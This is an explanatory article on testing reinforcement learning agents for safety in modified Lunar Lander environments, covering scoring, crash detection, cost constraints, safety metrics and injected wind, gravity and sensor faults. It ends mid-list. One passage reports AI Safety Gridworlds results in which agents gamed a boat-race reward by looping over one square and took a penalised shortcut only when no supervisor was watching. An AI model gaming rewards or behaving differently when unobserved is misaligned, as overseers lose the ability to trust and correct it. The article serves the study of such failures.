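# Testing the safety of reinforcement learning agents in modified benchmark environments

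## The standard Lunar Lander task and why researchers modify it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Most of this training takes place in simulation, where a crash harms nobody. A program that does well there may still behave dangerously when the wind picks up, an engine fails, or the quickest route runs close to an obstacle. To find out in advance, researchers modify a well-known simulated task to include such conditions, then count the collisions and other failures.

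Lunar Lander is a common choice for this work. It is a two-dimensional game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad, and it comes with Gymnasium, a free software library that gives reinforcement learning tasks a common programming interface. In *Gymnasium*, Kwiatkowski, Towers and colleagues (2024) group it with two other tasks that run on the Box2D physics engine and call the group "still very tractable" for learning algorithms. A more recent paper, *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026), tests a new training method on the current version, LunarLander-v3, with and without wind.

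### One landing, step by step

The agent is the program that flies the lander. The environment is the simulated task it acts in, which includes the ground, gravity, engines and scoring rules. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then calculates the physics and returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions.

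An episode is one attempt, from the starting position at the top of the screen to an ending or a step limit. A successful landing typically takes around 200 steps (*Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, 2025), or about four seconds of simulated flight. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards.

Murphy (2024) defines return more generally in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Training algorithms commonly use a γ just below 1, so later rewards count for less. Test scores for Lunar Lander use γ = 1, which gives the plain sum of rewards.

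A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. If a tester resets the environment twice with the same test-episode seed and the agent takes the same actions, the two flights should be identical. Training uses separate seeds, which fix choices such as the network's starting weights. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies, so a result is hard to interpret unless the paper states which kind of seed was varied.

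### The rules and the score

The rules below come from the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, the official documentation for LunarLander-v3, and from *lunar_lander.py*, the source file of the previous version.

At each step the agent observes eight numbers:

- the horizontal and vertical position, measured from the pad
- the horizontal and vertical velocity
- the angle and the angular velocity
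- two yes-or-no values, one for each leg, that record contact with the ground.

None of the eight observation values describes the shape of the ground on either side of the pad. The agent has four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main, or right engine. Fuel is unlimited. Another variant has continuous throttle.

Most of the reward comes from a quantity that the source file names "shaping". It measures how good the lander's present situation is:

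$$\Phi = -100\sqrt{x^2+y^2} \;-\; 100\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2} \;-\; 100\,|\theta| \;+\; 10\,L_1 \;+\; 10\,L_2$$

Here *x* and *y* are the lander's position, *v<sub>x</sub>* and *v<sub>y</sub>* its velocity, and θ its angle in radians. *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> equal 1 when the corresponding leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. The reward for a step is the change in Φ since the previous step, minus 0.3 points if the main engine fired and 0.03 if a side engine fired. The lander therefore earns points for coming closer to the pad, slowing down and levelling out. It also gains 10 points when a leg touches the ground and loses them if that leg bounces off.

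When an episode ends in a crash or a landing, the environment's code replaces this reward on the last step with −100 or +100, respectively. Older descriptions instead present the 100 points as an addition to the step's reward.

Because each shaping reward is a difference in Φ, the shaping rewards in an episode add up to the final value of Φ minus its starting value. With the constants in the source file, the lander starts about 1.41 units above the pad, so the descent adds about 141 points. The two legs add 20 and coming to rest adds 100. A simple hand-written controller loses about 30 points for fuel, according to a comment in the code. A good landing therefore scores roughly a little over 230, plus the points the lander gains by losing the speed from its initial push. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a similar range of 100 to 140 points for descending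 to the pad and stopping. The documentation counts an episode as a solution if it scores at least 200.

### How the program detects a crash

Box2D reports every contact between two simulated objects to a piece of code called `ContactDetector`. If either object is the lander's body, the detector sets the `game_over` flag to true. If either is a leg, it only records that the leg is on the ground. If the flag is true at the end of the step, the environment ends the episode and gives a reward of −100.

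A lander counts as crashed if its body touches the ground, whatever its speed. A hard landing on both legs is therefore not a crash if the body stays clear of the ground, but a gentle landing becomes one if the lander then tips over and its body touches a slope.

An episode can end in four ways:

| What happens | How the program recognises it | Reward on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The lander's body touches the ground | −100 |
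| Flight off the side of the screen | The horizontal position reaches 1 or −1 | −100 |
| Landing | The physics engine finds the lander at rest, on the pad or elsewhere | +100 |
| Time-out | The episode reaches 1,000 steps | The ordinary step reward |

A lander receives the same −100 penalty for drifting off the side as for crashing, so a crash cannot be identified from the penalty alone. A lander can also receive the +100 reward without reaching the pad.

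Gymnasium also distinguishes termination, where an episode ends because of the state of the task, from truncation, where it ends because of a time limit. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use a motor race to explain why the difference affects behaviour. If the race terminates after the last lap, an agent loses no reward when its car would crash just past the finishing line, so it can learn to drive that way. If the race is truncated instead, the learning algorithm estimates the rewards that would have followed, so the agent has a reason to keep the car under control.

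The source file quoted here is from the older LunarLander-v2. The documented changes in v3 concern the wind, the permitted range of observations, and a fault that could make identical runs differ, and none of them alters the crash rule. *gmgn 0.4.3*, an independent Rust version of LunarLander-v3, contains the same test for contact with the body.

### What already varies between episodes

The standard task is not a fixed puzzle. Three things change at random, even with the wind off, which is the default.

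The ground on either side of the pad is different in each episode, but the pad is always flat, in the same place and a fifth of the screen wide. The program draws random heights along the width of the screen, sets the ones in the middle to a constant value, and smooths the result.

The lander also starts with a random push, made up of a horizontal and a vertical force, each drawn from between −1,000 and 1,000 in the simulator's units. In the original code, a comment beside the constant that sets this limit already suggested changing the task, with the words "Set 1500 to make game harder".

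Finally, two random numbers shift the strength and direction of the engines' thrust on every step. The main engine's force along the lander's axis varies between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value. This variation is named "dispersion" in the source file.

Everything else stays the same. Gravity is constant, the eight observations are exact, and an engine always fires when the agent fires it.

### Cost as a second signal

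The return combines safety with the designer's other goals. To study safety on its own, researchers make the environment produce a second number at each step, called the cost, which records unsafe events separately from the reward. In Lunar Lander, the simplest cost is 1 on the step when the lander's body touches the ground and 0 on every other step.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced an early set of safety benchmarks, explains the purpose of a separate cost with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the pay is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. With a separate cost, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

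The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of a task in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit on it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, proposed it as the standard way to state safety requirements in this field. For a single cost and episodes of limited length, the problem is:

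$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right] \le d$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the policy, and the maximum is over all policies that satisfy the constraint.
- *t* is the number of the step, and *T* is the number of steps in the episode.
- *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and *c<sub>t</sub>* is the cost at step *t*, which is never negative.
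- 𝔼<sub>π</sub> is the average over all the episodes that could occur under policy π, given the randomness of the environment and of the policy itself.
- *d* is the cost budget, the average total cost per episode that the designer will accept.

The agent should collect as much return as it can while keeping its average total cost per episode at or below *d*. With the simple crash cost above, each episode has a total cost of either 0 or 1, so the average cost is the crash rate. Setting *d* = 0.01 therefore allows at most one episode in a hundred to end in a crash.

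The budget means something different when a cost can recur at every step. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark of simulated robots, uses several such costs, including one for each step above a speed limit. It counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode, over 128 test episodes, stays below 25, so a policy can break the speed limit in every episode and still pass.

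The constraint also limits only the average cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy may satisfy the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. An average cost of 1 could come from one unsafe event in each of a hundred episodes, or from a hundred events in one episode and none in the rest, and for many real systems these are very different risks.

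Discounting also causes confusion, because many papers define the cost with a discount factor, as they do the return, but then report undiscounted totals. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the limit has to be on the same scale as the cost it limits. With γ = 0.99, a crash with a cost of 1 adds only about 0.13 to the discounted total if it happens at step 200 of a landing, and less than 0.02 at step 400. A tester who wants a crash rate should use the undiscounted sum.

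### Why a score of 200 says little about safety

Researchers usually report the average return over many episodes, which can hide crashes. Suppose a policy earns 260 points for each safe landing and −100 for each crash. If it crashes in one episode out of six, it averages 200. A policy that never crashes could have the same average because it burns more fuel or comes to rest away from the pad.

The standard conditions are also mild, and performance in them is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. *CARL* (2021), a benchmark that varies the physics of familiar tasks, trained Lunar Lander agents on a narrow range of gravity and then tested them on other planets. The agents crashed more often where gravity was high. Agents can also fail when gravity is unchanged. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool for trained policies, searched for initial pushes that would cause a policy to land unsafely. The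 policy handled most pushes, but random trials showed that it was especially unsafe when the push was downwards and to the right, so a policy with a good average can still have a specific, repeatable weakness.

The standard task has little conflict between scoring well and staying safe. The ground is the only thing the lander can hit, and a slow, level descent to the pad is both the safe route and the one that earns the most points. The fuel penalty gives a slight reason to brake late, but it totals only about 30 points over a whole landing, while the difference between the landing bonus (+100) and the crash penalty (−100) is 200. An agent that only pursues reward would therefore fly much like one that also avoids danger.

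Ray and colleagues checked their own benchmark for this problem. They trained ordinary agents, with no cost constraint, to show that the tasks were not "trivially" safe, meaning that good performance did not automatically produce safe behaviour. Standard Lunar Lander was not designed to pass such a check, so researchers who want to measure caution have to add a risk for the agent to avoid.

### The 2016 proposal

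The idea of building environments for this purpose goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One was safe exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results are unknown, and outside a game some of those actions could destroy the agent or damage its surroundings.

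As a possible experiment, the paper suggested a suite of toy environments in which careless agents would run into catastrophes, but where the dangers followed enough of a pattern for capable agents to predict and avoid them. Autonomous helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already had this feature to some extent, but the paper warned that their catastrophes might be idiosyncratic, so that agents would learn to avoid only those particular accidents. It therefore asked for a broad set of environments with "conceptually distinct pitfalls", both physical and abstract. The eventual goal was a single agent design that could learn to avoid catastrophe in all of them.

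The same concern applies to a modified Lunar Lander. If a boulder always stands to the left of the pad, an agent can learn to approach from the right, and a low crash rate will show only that it learned that route.

The 2016 proposal was about harm during learning, whereas many later tests examine the trained policy. Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the return and cost of the final policy as well as the average cost over all of training. Their Safety Gym places a robot among clutter and rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path. Tomilin and colleagues trace a line of benchmarks from simple grid worlds in 2017 through Safety Gym to their own suite of eight tasks, each with a cost signal and three levels of difficulty. They compared seven safe reinforcement learning methods on this suite, and none was best across all the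 tasks.

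## Defining an unsafe event and recording it apart from the score

Before adding wind or obstacles, a tester has to decide which events count as unsafe and make the program record them. The standard Lunar Lander code does not record unsafe events. In *lunar_lander.py*, the dictionary returned at each step for extra information is always empty.

### Five ways a landing can end

A safety test of Lunar Lander needs to separate five endings: the lander crashes, leaves the view, runs out of time, comes to rest off the pad or comes to rest on it. The final reward is the same for crashing as for leaving the view, and the same for resting on the pad as for resting off it, so a tester who saves only the rewards cannot work out the crash rate afterwards.

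The program does hold the necessary information while it runs. When an episode ends, and before the environment resets, the tester's own code can make these checks in order:

1. If the `game_over` flag is true, record a crash.
2. Otherwise, if the horizontal position has reached 1 or −1, record an exit.
3. Otherwise, if the physics engine finds the lander at rest, record rest on the pad when the horizontal position is between −0.2 and 0.2, and rest off the pad when it is not.
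4. Otherwise, record a time-out.

The order matters because a lander can hit the ground and leave the view on the same step, and a safety test should count that as a crash.

Some of these categories need to be defined more precisely. The limits of −0.2 and 0.2 apply to the lander's centre, so a lander centred at 0.19 has one leg beyond the edge of the pad. A strict test would require both legs to be on the pad. The code checks only for horizontal exits, so a lander that climbs off the top of the screen can stay there until it drifts off sideways or runs out of time.

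An episode can time out because the agent hovers for 1,000 steps, or because it lands safely but keeps firing an engine, so the simulator never treats the lander as at rest. The two leg-contact values distinguish these cases.

Time-outs also affect how to read a crash rate. Suppose an agent hovers until the time limit in 50% of its episodes, crashes in 2% and lands in 48%. Its crash rate is 2%, but it crashes in 4% of the episodes in which it comes down. Reporting the share of episodes with each of the five endings avoids this confusion.

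*Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026) gives a breakdown of this kind for a simulated rocket. In 100,000 test episodes, there were 96,656 successful touchdowns, 3,237 failed touchdowns, 107 time-outs and no exits. All but two of the time-outs came in the most severe weather, which the success rate alone would not show.

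### How the average return can rank a crashing agent first

Suppose agent A scores 240 in every episode and never crashes. Agent B scores 265 in 95% of episodes and −150 in the remaining 5%, when it crashes. B's average return is

$$0.95 \times 265 + 0.05 \times (-150) = 244.25,$$

so a table of average returns puts B first. With these scores, B stays ahead until its crash rate passes about 6%.

A large enough crash penalty would put A ahead of B, but how large depends on how often B crashes. A crashing episode would have to score below −235 if B crashes in 5% of episodes, and below −2,235 if it crashes in 1%. The tester would therefore need to know the crash rate before choosing a penalty to reveal that rate.

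The same difficulty arises in training. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a set height. An ordinary agent penalized for breaking the limit did about as well as one trained with their constrained method when the penalty had the right weight. But the right weight varied greatly between tasks, and they found no clear way to choose it in advance. In a drone task, larger penalties made training unstable.

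### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Recording collisions separately solves only part of the problem, because testers can reasonably count them in several ways. Suppose a tester adds floating rocks to Lunar Lander and lets the flight continue after a collision. Policy C flies fast and takes 4 seconds per episode. It hits rocks in 4 episodes out of 100, each time bouncing between them and making five contacts, the fastest at 6 units per second. Policy D takes 16 seconds per episode. It hits a rock in 8 episodes out of 100, once each time, at 1 unit per second.

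| Measure | Policy C | Policy D | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with a collision | 4% | 8% | C |
| Fastest impact in each episode, averaged over all episodes (0 if none) | 0.24 | 0.08 | D |
| Collisions per episode | 0.20 | 0.08 | D |
| Episodes with a collision, per minute of flight | 0.6 | 0.3 | D |

All four figures are correct. The tester has to choose the one that measures the harm of concern, and should do so before seeing the results.

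### Yes-or-no events and graded severity

A yes-or-no event is easy to count and explain, but it gives every failure the same weight. In *DreamLander* (2026), a test of a learned controller for a simulated planetary lander, 8 of 100 landings count as crashes. Two reached the target area and failed only because they exceeded the touchdown limit of 0.3 metres per second by 0.14 to 0.98 metres per second. One landed at an acceptable speed but outside the target area, and five failed on both speed and position. The paper also gives a success rate of 98%, which contradicts its count of 92 successful landings.

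A label can also combine different kinds of failure. Of the 3,237 failed touchdowns that Chowdhury and Joshi counted, 2,677 were at acceptable speeds and only missed the pad. The other 560 broke a speed limit. The rate of failed touchdowns is 3.2%, but for someone concerned about hard impacts, the relevant rate is 0.56%.

The opposite error is to leave a danger out of the definition. Chowdhury and Joshi's rule for success covered position and speed but not tilt, and one "successful" rocket touched down at an angle of 50.71 degrees. They suggest adding a limit of 10 degrees, but say they can't calculate the exact result from their summary statistics. About 5% of the successful landings had a tilt above 10.1 degrees, so at most about 91.8% of all episodes would have passed, compared with the reported 96.7%. A tester who saves the speed, angle and position at every touchdown can apply a new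 definition later without repeating the test.

Touchdown speed is the obvious graded measure for Lunar Lander, but the program reads the velocity after the physics engine has resolved the collision, so the value on the contact step may be well below the impact speed. The value from the previous step is a better estimate. The observed velocities are also scaled. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the horizontal velocity has to be multiplied by 5 and the vertical by 7.5 to give units per second.

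Clearance is the smallest distance between the lander and an obstacle during a flight. It records near misses, so it can distinguish between two policies that have had no collisions. If one policy always passes 2 units from the rocks and the other 0.1 units, a small gust is more likely to make the second one collide.

Some designers combine several quantities into one severity score. During training, Chowdhury and Joshi's agent lost 15 points for any failed touchdown, up to 15 more for excess vertical speed, up to 8 each for missing the pad and for excess horizontal speed, and up to 5 for tilt. These weights reflect the designer's judgement about which faults are worse. Testers who use such a score should also report the separate quantities, since the same total can come from a fast impact or several smaller faults.

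Measuring how often agents exceed a safety limit can lead to a different conclusion about which is safer than measuring by how much they exceed it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A-Lag exceeded its cost budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%, but in those episodes A-Lag went over by about 12 on average and Safe AD by about 6. Averaged over all episodes, with those within the budget counted as zero, the excess was about 2.2 for both.

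For this reason, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) separately measures the share of episodes over the limit, the size of the violations and the average cost. Its violation rate covers the episodes used for training, so it describes the learning process, not the finished policy. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) instead measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which can exceed the limit even when the overall average does not.

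### Ending the episode or continuing after a collision

Lunar Lander ends the episode at a crash. This suits an event that would destroy the vehicle, and it gives a simple crash rate because each episode can contain only one crash. However, the test cannot measure anything after the crash, such as a second collision.

Many benchmarks, like CRAX, add up the cost of unsafe events instead of stopping the robot, so the result depends on the budget. *EpiFlow* (2026) counts all violations in an episode and treats a policy as safe if the total is below 10.

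A training method may count unsafe events differently from the benchmark used to test it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents under a survival constraint, then tests them on Safety Gymnasium tasks, where an episode's total cost is limited to 25. The paper cautions that a mismatch between the constraint and the cost limit does not necessarily mean that the method has failed.

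If the simulation can continue realistically after a collision, it is usually better to let it run and record the time of every collision. The tester can then calculate both the share of episodes with a collision and the number of collisions per episode from the same log. However, the rule for whether a collision ends the episode should be the same in training and testing, because an agent whose training episodes always ended at the first collision has never learned what to do after one.

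Ending an episode early also affects what the agent learns. The agent loses any rewards still to come, which acts as a penalty. But if each remaining step would have brought a negative reward, ending early is a benefit, and the agent may learn to crash sooner.

### Counting per episode or per unit of time

A landing is a single task with most of its danger near the ground, so crashes are most naturally counted per episode. Counting them per minute would favour an agent that hovers for a long time before a risky descent. For a delivery robot that works all day, collisions per hour or per kilometre would be more useful.

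The share of episodes with at least one violation also depends on how long the episodes last. If a robot has a 1% chance of a violation in each second, independently of what happened before, it will have at least one violation in about 10% of ten-second episodes and 45% of one-minute episodes. Mestres and colleagues report this share for episodes that all last ten seconds, so their figures would not be comparable with those from a longer test of the same robot.

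### A speed limit for the whole flight

How safety is counted also matters when the count becomes part of training. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on the older LunarLander-v2. They noticed that an agent trained only for reward often flew fast, so they set a speed limit of 0.9 and counted an episode as safe only if the lander stayed below it at every step, not just at touchdown. They trained each type of agent ten times and tested every policy in 200 episodes.

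| Constraint used in training | Average share of wholly safe episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Cumulative | 89.0% |
| Probabilistic, first version | 93.3% |
| Probabilistic, second version | 95.3% |

The two probabilistic versions differ in how they estimate the way a policy change affects safety, and the second gives less noisy estimates. The agent with no constraint averaged more than 200 points, which solves the task by the usual standard, but it broke the speed limit in almost one episode in six.

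The probabilistic constraint applies to whole episodes. For an allowed failure rate δ, it requires

$$P(\text{every step is safe}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The cumulative constraint applies to the average number of safe steps. In its simplest form it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of safe steps}}{\text{number of steps}}\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Suppose δ is 0.05 and every flight lasts 200 steps. A policy that breaks the speed limit for 2 steps in every flight is safe on 99% of steps, so it meets the cumulative constraint, although none of its flights is completely safe. Another policy breaks the limit for 100 steps in 4% of its flights and never in the others. It is safe on 98% of steps and in 96% of flights, so it meets both constraints.

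A stricter cumulative constraint can guarantee the probabilistic one, because the chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the average number of unsafe steps per episode. If that average is at most 0.05, at least 95% of episodes are entirely safe. But the stricter constraint also excludes some policies that are safe enough. A policy that breaks the limit for 20 steps in 1% of its flights averages 0.2 unsafe steps per flight, so it fails the stricter constraint even though 99% of its flights are safe. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy under the probabilistic constraint therefore achieves at least as much return as the best policy under the stricter cumulative one.

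Their experiment supports the probabilistic constraint, but the size of the advantage is harder to interpret. They state a safety level of 95% for both types of constraint. If the cumulative agents used the simple form, they had an easier target, because they could break the speed limit for an average of 10 steps in a 200-step flight. If they used the strict form, a policy that met it would have been completely safe in at least 95% of episodes, so the result of 89.0% means that training did not reach the target. Either way, the quality of the two learning methods does not explain all of the difference.

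The speed limit is also a rough measure of danger, since it treats fast flight high above the ground the same as a fast approach to the surface. The position values in the paper match those in Lunar Lander's observations. If the velocity values do too, the limit allows a vertical speed of up to 6.75 units per second but a horizontal speed of only 4.5.

Chen and colleagues also found that the probabilistic agents were safer than the cumulative agents in two Safety Gym navigation tasks. The probabilistic agents were safe in 94.3% of cases in one task and 99.1% in the other, while the cumulative agents were safe in about 89.4% of cases in each. This evidence is weaker because they tested each of the ten policies only five times and the results for the cumulative agents varied widely.

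Later work suggests that the best measure for testing an agent may be a poor signal for training it. Mestres and colleagues found that the yes-or-no constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives the agent so little information. They trained with a smoothed version of the strict cumulative constraint, which also encourages the robot to stay away from the edge of the safe region. They still judged the results by the share of episodes with any violation.

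### Safety measures hidden from the agent

In the experiments on speed limits, the constrained agents received information about safety during training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes tests, built at the AI company DeepMind, that withhold this information. In each test environment, an agent moves around a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent receives rewards from a reward function, while a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers actually want, including safety.

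In a robustness problem, the two functions are identical, and the difficulty is to keep earning reward when conditions are hard or unfamiliar. In a specification problem, they differ, so an agent can earn a high reward while doing something the designers do not want.

The boat race environment is a specification problem. The agent receives 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one arrow. In another environment, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, but the performance function always subtracts them. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to go back and forth in the boat race and to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

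They trained each agent with 20 seeds but discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variation. That is reasonable for showing what an algorithm usually learns, but it would remove some of the most important cases from a test of how often training produces a dangerous policy.

The same division applies to Lunar Lander. Adding wind creates a robustness problem, because the reward already penalises crashes. Adding a speed limit without including it in the reward creates a specification problem. According to Leike and colleagues, agents have an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because doing so earns them more reward, but they have no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They therefore suggest giving specification problems higher priority.

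When an agent fails a test based on a rule it has never received, the failure is evidence about the combination of reward and algorithm. It provides little evidence about whether the algorithm could follow the rule if it had access to it. One could object that such a test is unfair to the agent. Leike and colleagues accept that the algorithms were not at fault for the poor results, since nobody had designed them for these problems, but defend the tests as a way to show what happens when a reward leaves something out.

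A tester who wants to know whether an algorithm can obey a limit has to supply the safety measure during training, but one who wants to know whether the ordinary reward is enough to produce safe behaviour should withhold it. One of the gridworlds supplies it by giving the agent its distance from the nearest water, which would destroy the agent. Both algorithms reached the goal but entered the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither had any means of using the extra information.

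A test can also give the agent a cost signal for crashes during training and reserve touchdown speed and clearance for the final evaluation. An agent should do well on all three measures if it avoids crashes by landing gently and keeping its distance, but not if it only just keeps its body off the ground.

The performance function in the gridworlds combines safety and success in a single number, so an agent that stays safe by doing nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal dangerously. A Lunar Lander test should avoid this by reporting crashes and completed landings separately.

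A withheld measure is useful only while it has no influence on the agent. Leike and colleagues say that training an agent by "peeking" at the performance function would not count as progress. The same applies to indirect influence. If a developer trains 50 policies and keeps the one with the lowest touchdown speed in the final evaluation, touchdown speed has become a selection criterion, so the developer needs new test episodes and another measure to check the result.

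## Varying wind, gravity, sensors and engines

The simplest way to make Lunar Lander harder is to change the flight conditions. A tester can switch on wind and adjust gravity through the environment's existing settings, and can add sensor and engine faults with a few lines of code. A disturbance is any such change to the physics, sensors or engines. The lander cannot steer around a disturbance as it could around a boulder, so the test measures how well the policy copes with it.

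### How the built-in wind works

When the wind is on, the environment pushes the lander sideways at every step. The source file, *lunar_lander.py*, calculates the force as

$$F_i = P \tanh\big(\sin(0.02\,i) + \sin(0.01\,\pi\, i)\big)$$

Here *P* is the wind power (15 by default), and *i* is a counter that starts at a random whole number between −9,999 and 9,999 and goes up by 1 at each step. A positive force pushes the lander right and a negative one pushes it left.

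The formula adds two waves, one repeating about every 314 steps (6.3 seconds) and the other every 200 steps (4 seconds). Their sum never repeats exactly because of the π in the second wave. The tanh function then flattens the peaks, so the force never exceeds about 96% of the wind power.

At *i* = 50, with the default power, the calculation is:

$$\sin(1) + \sin(\pi/2) = 0.841 + 1 = 1.841$$

$$F_{50} = 15 \times \tanh(1.841) = 15 \times 0.951 \approx 14.3$$

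A wind force of 14.3 is 29% of the lander's weight. The lander's body has an area of 0.963 square units and a density of 5, which gives a mass of 4.82. The two legs add 0.14, for a total of 4.96. With gravity at 10, the lander weighs about 50 units.

Based on the constants in the source file, a side engine pushes an upright lander sideways with an average force of about 12 while it fires, and the main engine pushes with about 87. A side engine therefore cannot resist a wind force of 14.3, so the lander has to lean about 16 degrees and use the main engine to hold its position.

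The wind changes slowly, so its pushes add up. The force points the same way from *i* = 0 to *i* = 100. Over those two seconds, it would push a lander about 4.4 units sideways if the lander stayed in the air and did not counter the wind with its engines. That is nearly half the distance from the centre of the pad to the edge of the screen.

None of the eight observation values describes the wind, so a policy that uses only the latest observation cannot distinguish wind from other causes of the lander's drift.

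The wind and the counter also stop as soon as a leg touches the ground, so the built-in wind cannot tip over a lander that has just touched down. Testers have to change the code to simulate that accident.

### Turbulence and gravity

Turbulence applies a torque that rotates the lander. The torque follows the same formula as the wind force, but with its own counter and a default power of 1.5, so at a count of 50 it is about 1.43. Given the shapes and densities in the code, an upright lander that does not counteract this torque for half a second will tilt by about 11 degrees.

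The `enable_wind` setting switches on both wind and turbulence, so a tester who wants to study wind alone has to set the turbulence power to 0. Otherwise, a difference between runs with and without wind could be partly due to turbulence.

The Farama Foundation recommends a wind power of up to 20 and a turbulence power of up to 2. In the older source file, higher values only produce a warning. Gravity, by contrast, must lie between 0 and −12. The default is −10, so a tester can make gravity much weaker but no more than 20% stronger.

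With default gravity, the main engine has to fire on about 57% of steps to hold the lander up, and at −12 this rises to 69%. A tester could remove the limit on gravity from the code, but beyond about −17.5 the main engine could not support the lander's weight even if it fired continuously. Almost every policy would then crash, so the test would not distinguish between them.

### The correction in version 3

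LunarLander-v2 had a flaw that affects any test with wind. The program chose the starting points of the two counters only once, when it created the environment, so the wind in each episode continued from where it had stopped in the last one. Version 3 draws new starting points at every reset "to ensure statistical independence between consecutive episodes", according to the Farama Foundation.

Under the old behaviour, successive episodes could begin at a similar point in one of the two waves, because a typical landing takes about 200 steps, the same length as that wave. A thousand such episodes would cover a narrower range of winds than a thousand independent ones.

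The agent's behaviour also affected the wind it faced next, because a slow flight advanced the counter further than a quick one. Two agents that started with the same wind would soon face different winds.

Version 2 also took the starting points from a general random number generator, not the one the test-episode seed controls, so resetting with the same seed reproduced the ground and the initial push but not the wind. Papers reporting results in wind should therefore state which version they used.

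### Faults in sensors and engines

Gadgil, Xin and Xu (2020) tested two types of agent in *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of disturbances in Lunar Lander. One used Sarsa, an older method, with observations grouped into coarse bands and estimates stored in a table. The other used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future return from each action. On the standard task, the best Sarsa agent averaged over 170 points and the best DQN agent over 200.

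They then added one disturbance at a time:

| Disturbance | What they changed | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | Random error in the horizontal position, with a standard deviation of 0.05 | Large loss of reward, and retraining with the noise made it worse | Retrained agent earned positive rewards but did less well than the original |
| Engine failure | On 20% of steps, the engines did not fire | Original agent averaged over 100, and retraining did not help | Original agent averaged over 100, and retraining helped |
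| Random force | A new random push at each step, in several sizes | Little change for small forces, clear loss for large ones | Same pattern, with rewards barely above 100 for the largest force |

The pad extends 0.2 on either side of its centre, and the position noise typically shifts a reading by 0.05, a quarter of that distance. If the lander is 0.05 to the right of the centre, about one reading in six will place it on the left, and the agent may steer the wrong way.

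Retraining did not reliably solve this problem. The retrained Sarsa agent stored what it learned under the wrong positions. Gadgil and colleagues got better results from an agent that kept its original estimates but averaged them over the positions where the lander might be.

They concluded that both methods were robust enough to handle the added uncertainty. Average rewards of about 100 are weak evidence for this, since they are well below the 200 points that count as a solution. If a safe landing earns 260 points and a crash −100, an agent that averages 100 crashes in 44% of episodes.

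The DQN agent's score of about 100 points under the largest random force is also puzzling, because that force was meant to average twice the engine power and be too strong for the agent to control. A difference in units may explain this. The source file sets the main engine's power constant to 13, but the force the engine produces averages about 87. If the random force was based on the constant, it averaged only 26, which the engine could resist.

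#### How long a fault lasts

How dangerous a fault is depends only partly on how much of the time it occurs. In the 2020 test, each step had an independent 20% chance of failure, so most failures lasted one or two steps. The main engine still delivered about 80% of its usual thrust when averaged over a second, more than enough to support the lander.

A single failure of 25 steps would be a different test, because the lander would fall freely for half a second and gain 5 units per second of downward speed. No policy could recover if this happened close to the ground. A tester should therefore report how long each fault lasts as well as how often it occurs.

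Some faults last for a whole episode. The rocket simulation by Chowdhury and Joshi draws a thrust error of up to 6% at the start of each flight and keeps it fixed. This error doesn't average out over the flight, but a policy may be able to correct for it by reacting to the rocket's speed.

#### Ready-made faults

A tester can add many faults without editing the environment, by using a wrapper. This is a piece of code that sits between the agent and the environment and alters what passes between them. In October 2024, Gymnasium added two wrappers that are useful here:

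- `DelayObservation` gives the agent old observations. In Lunar Lander, each step of delay is 20 milliseconds.
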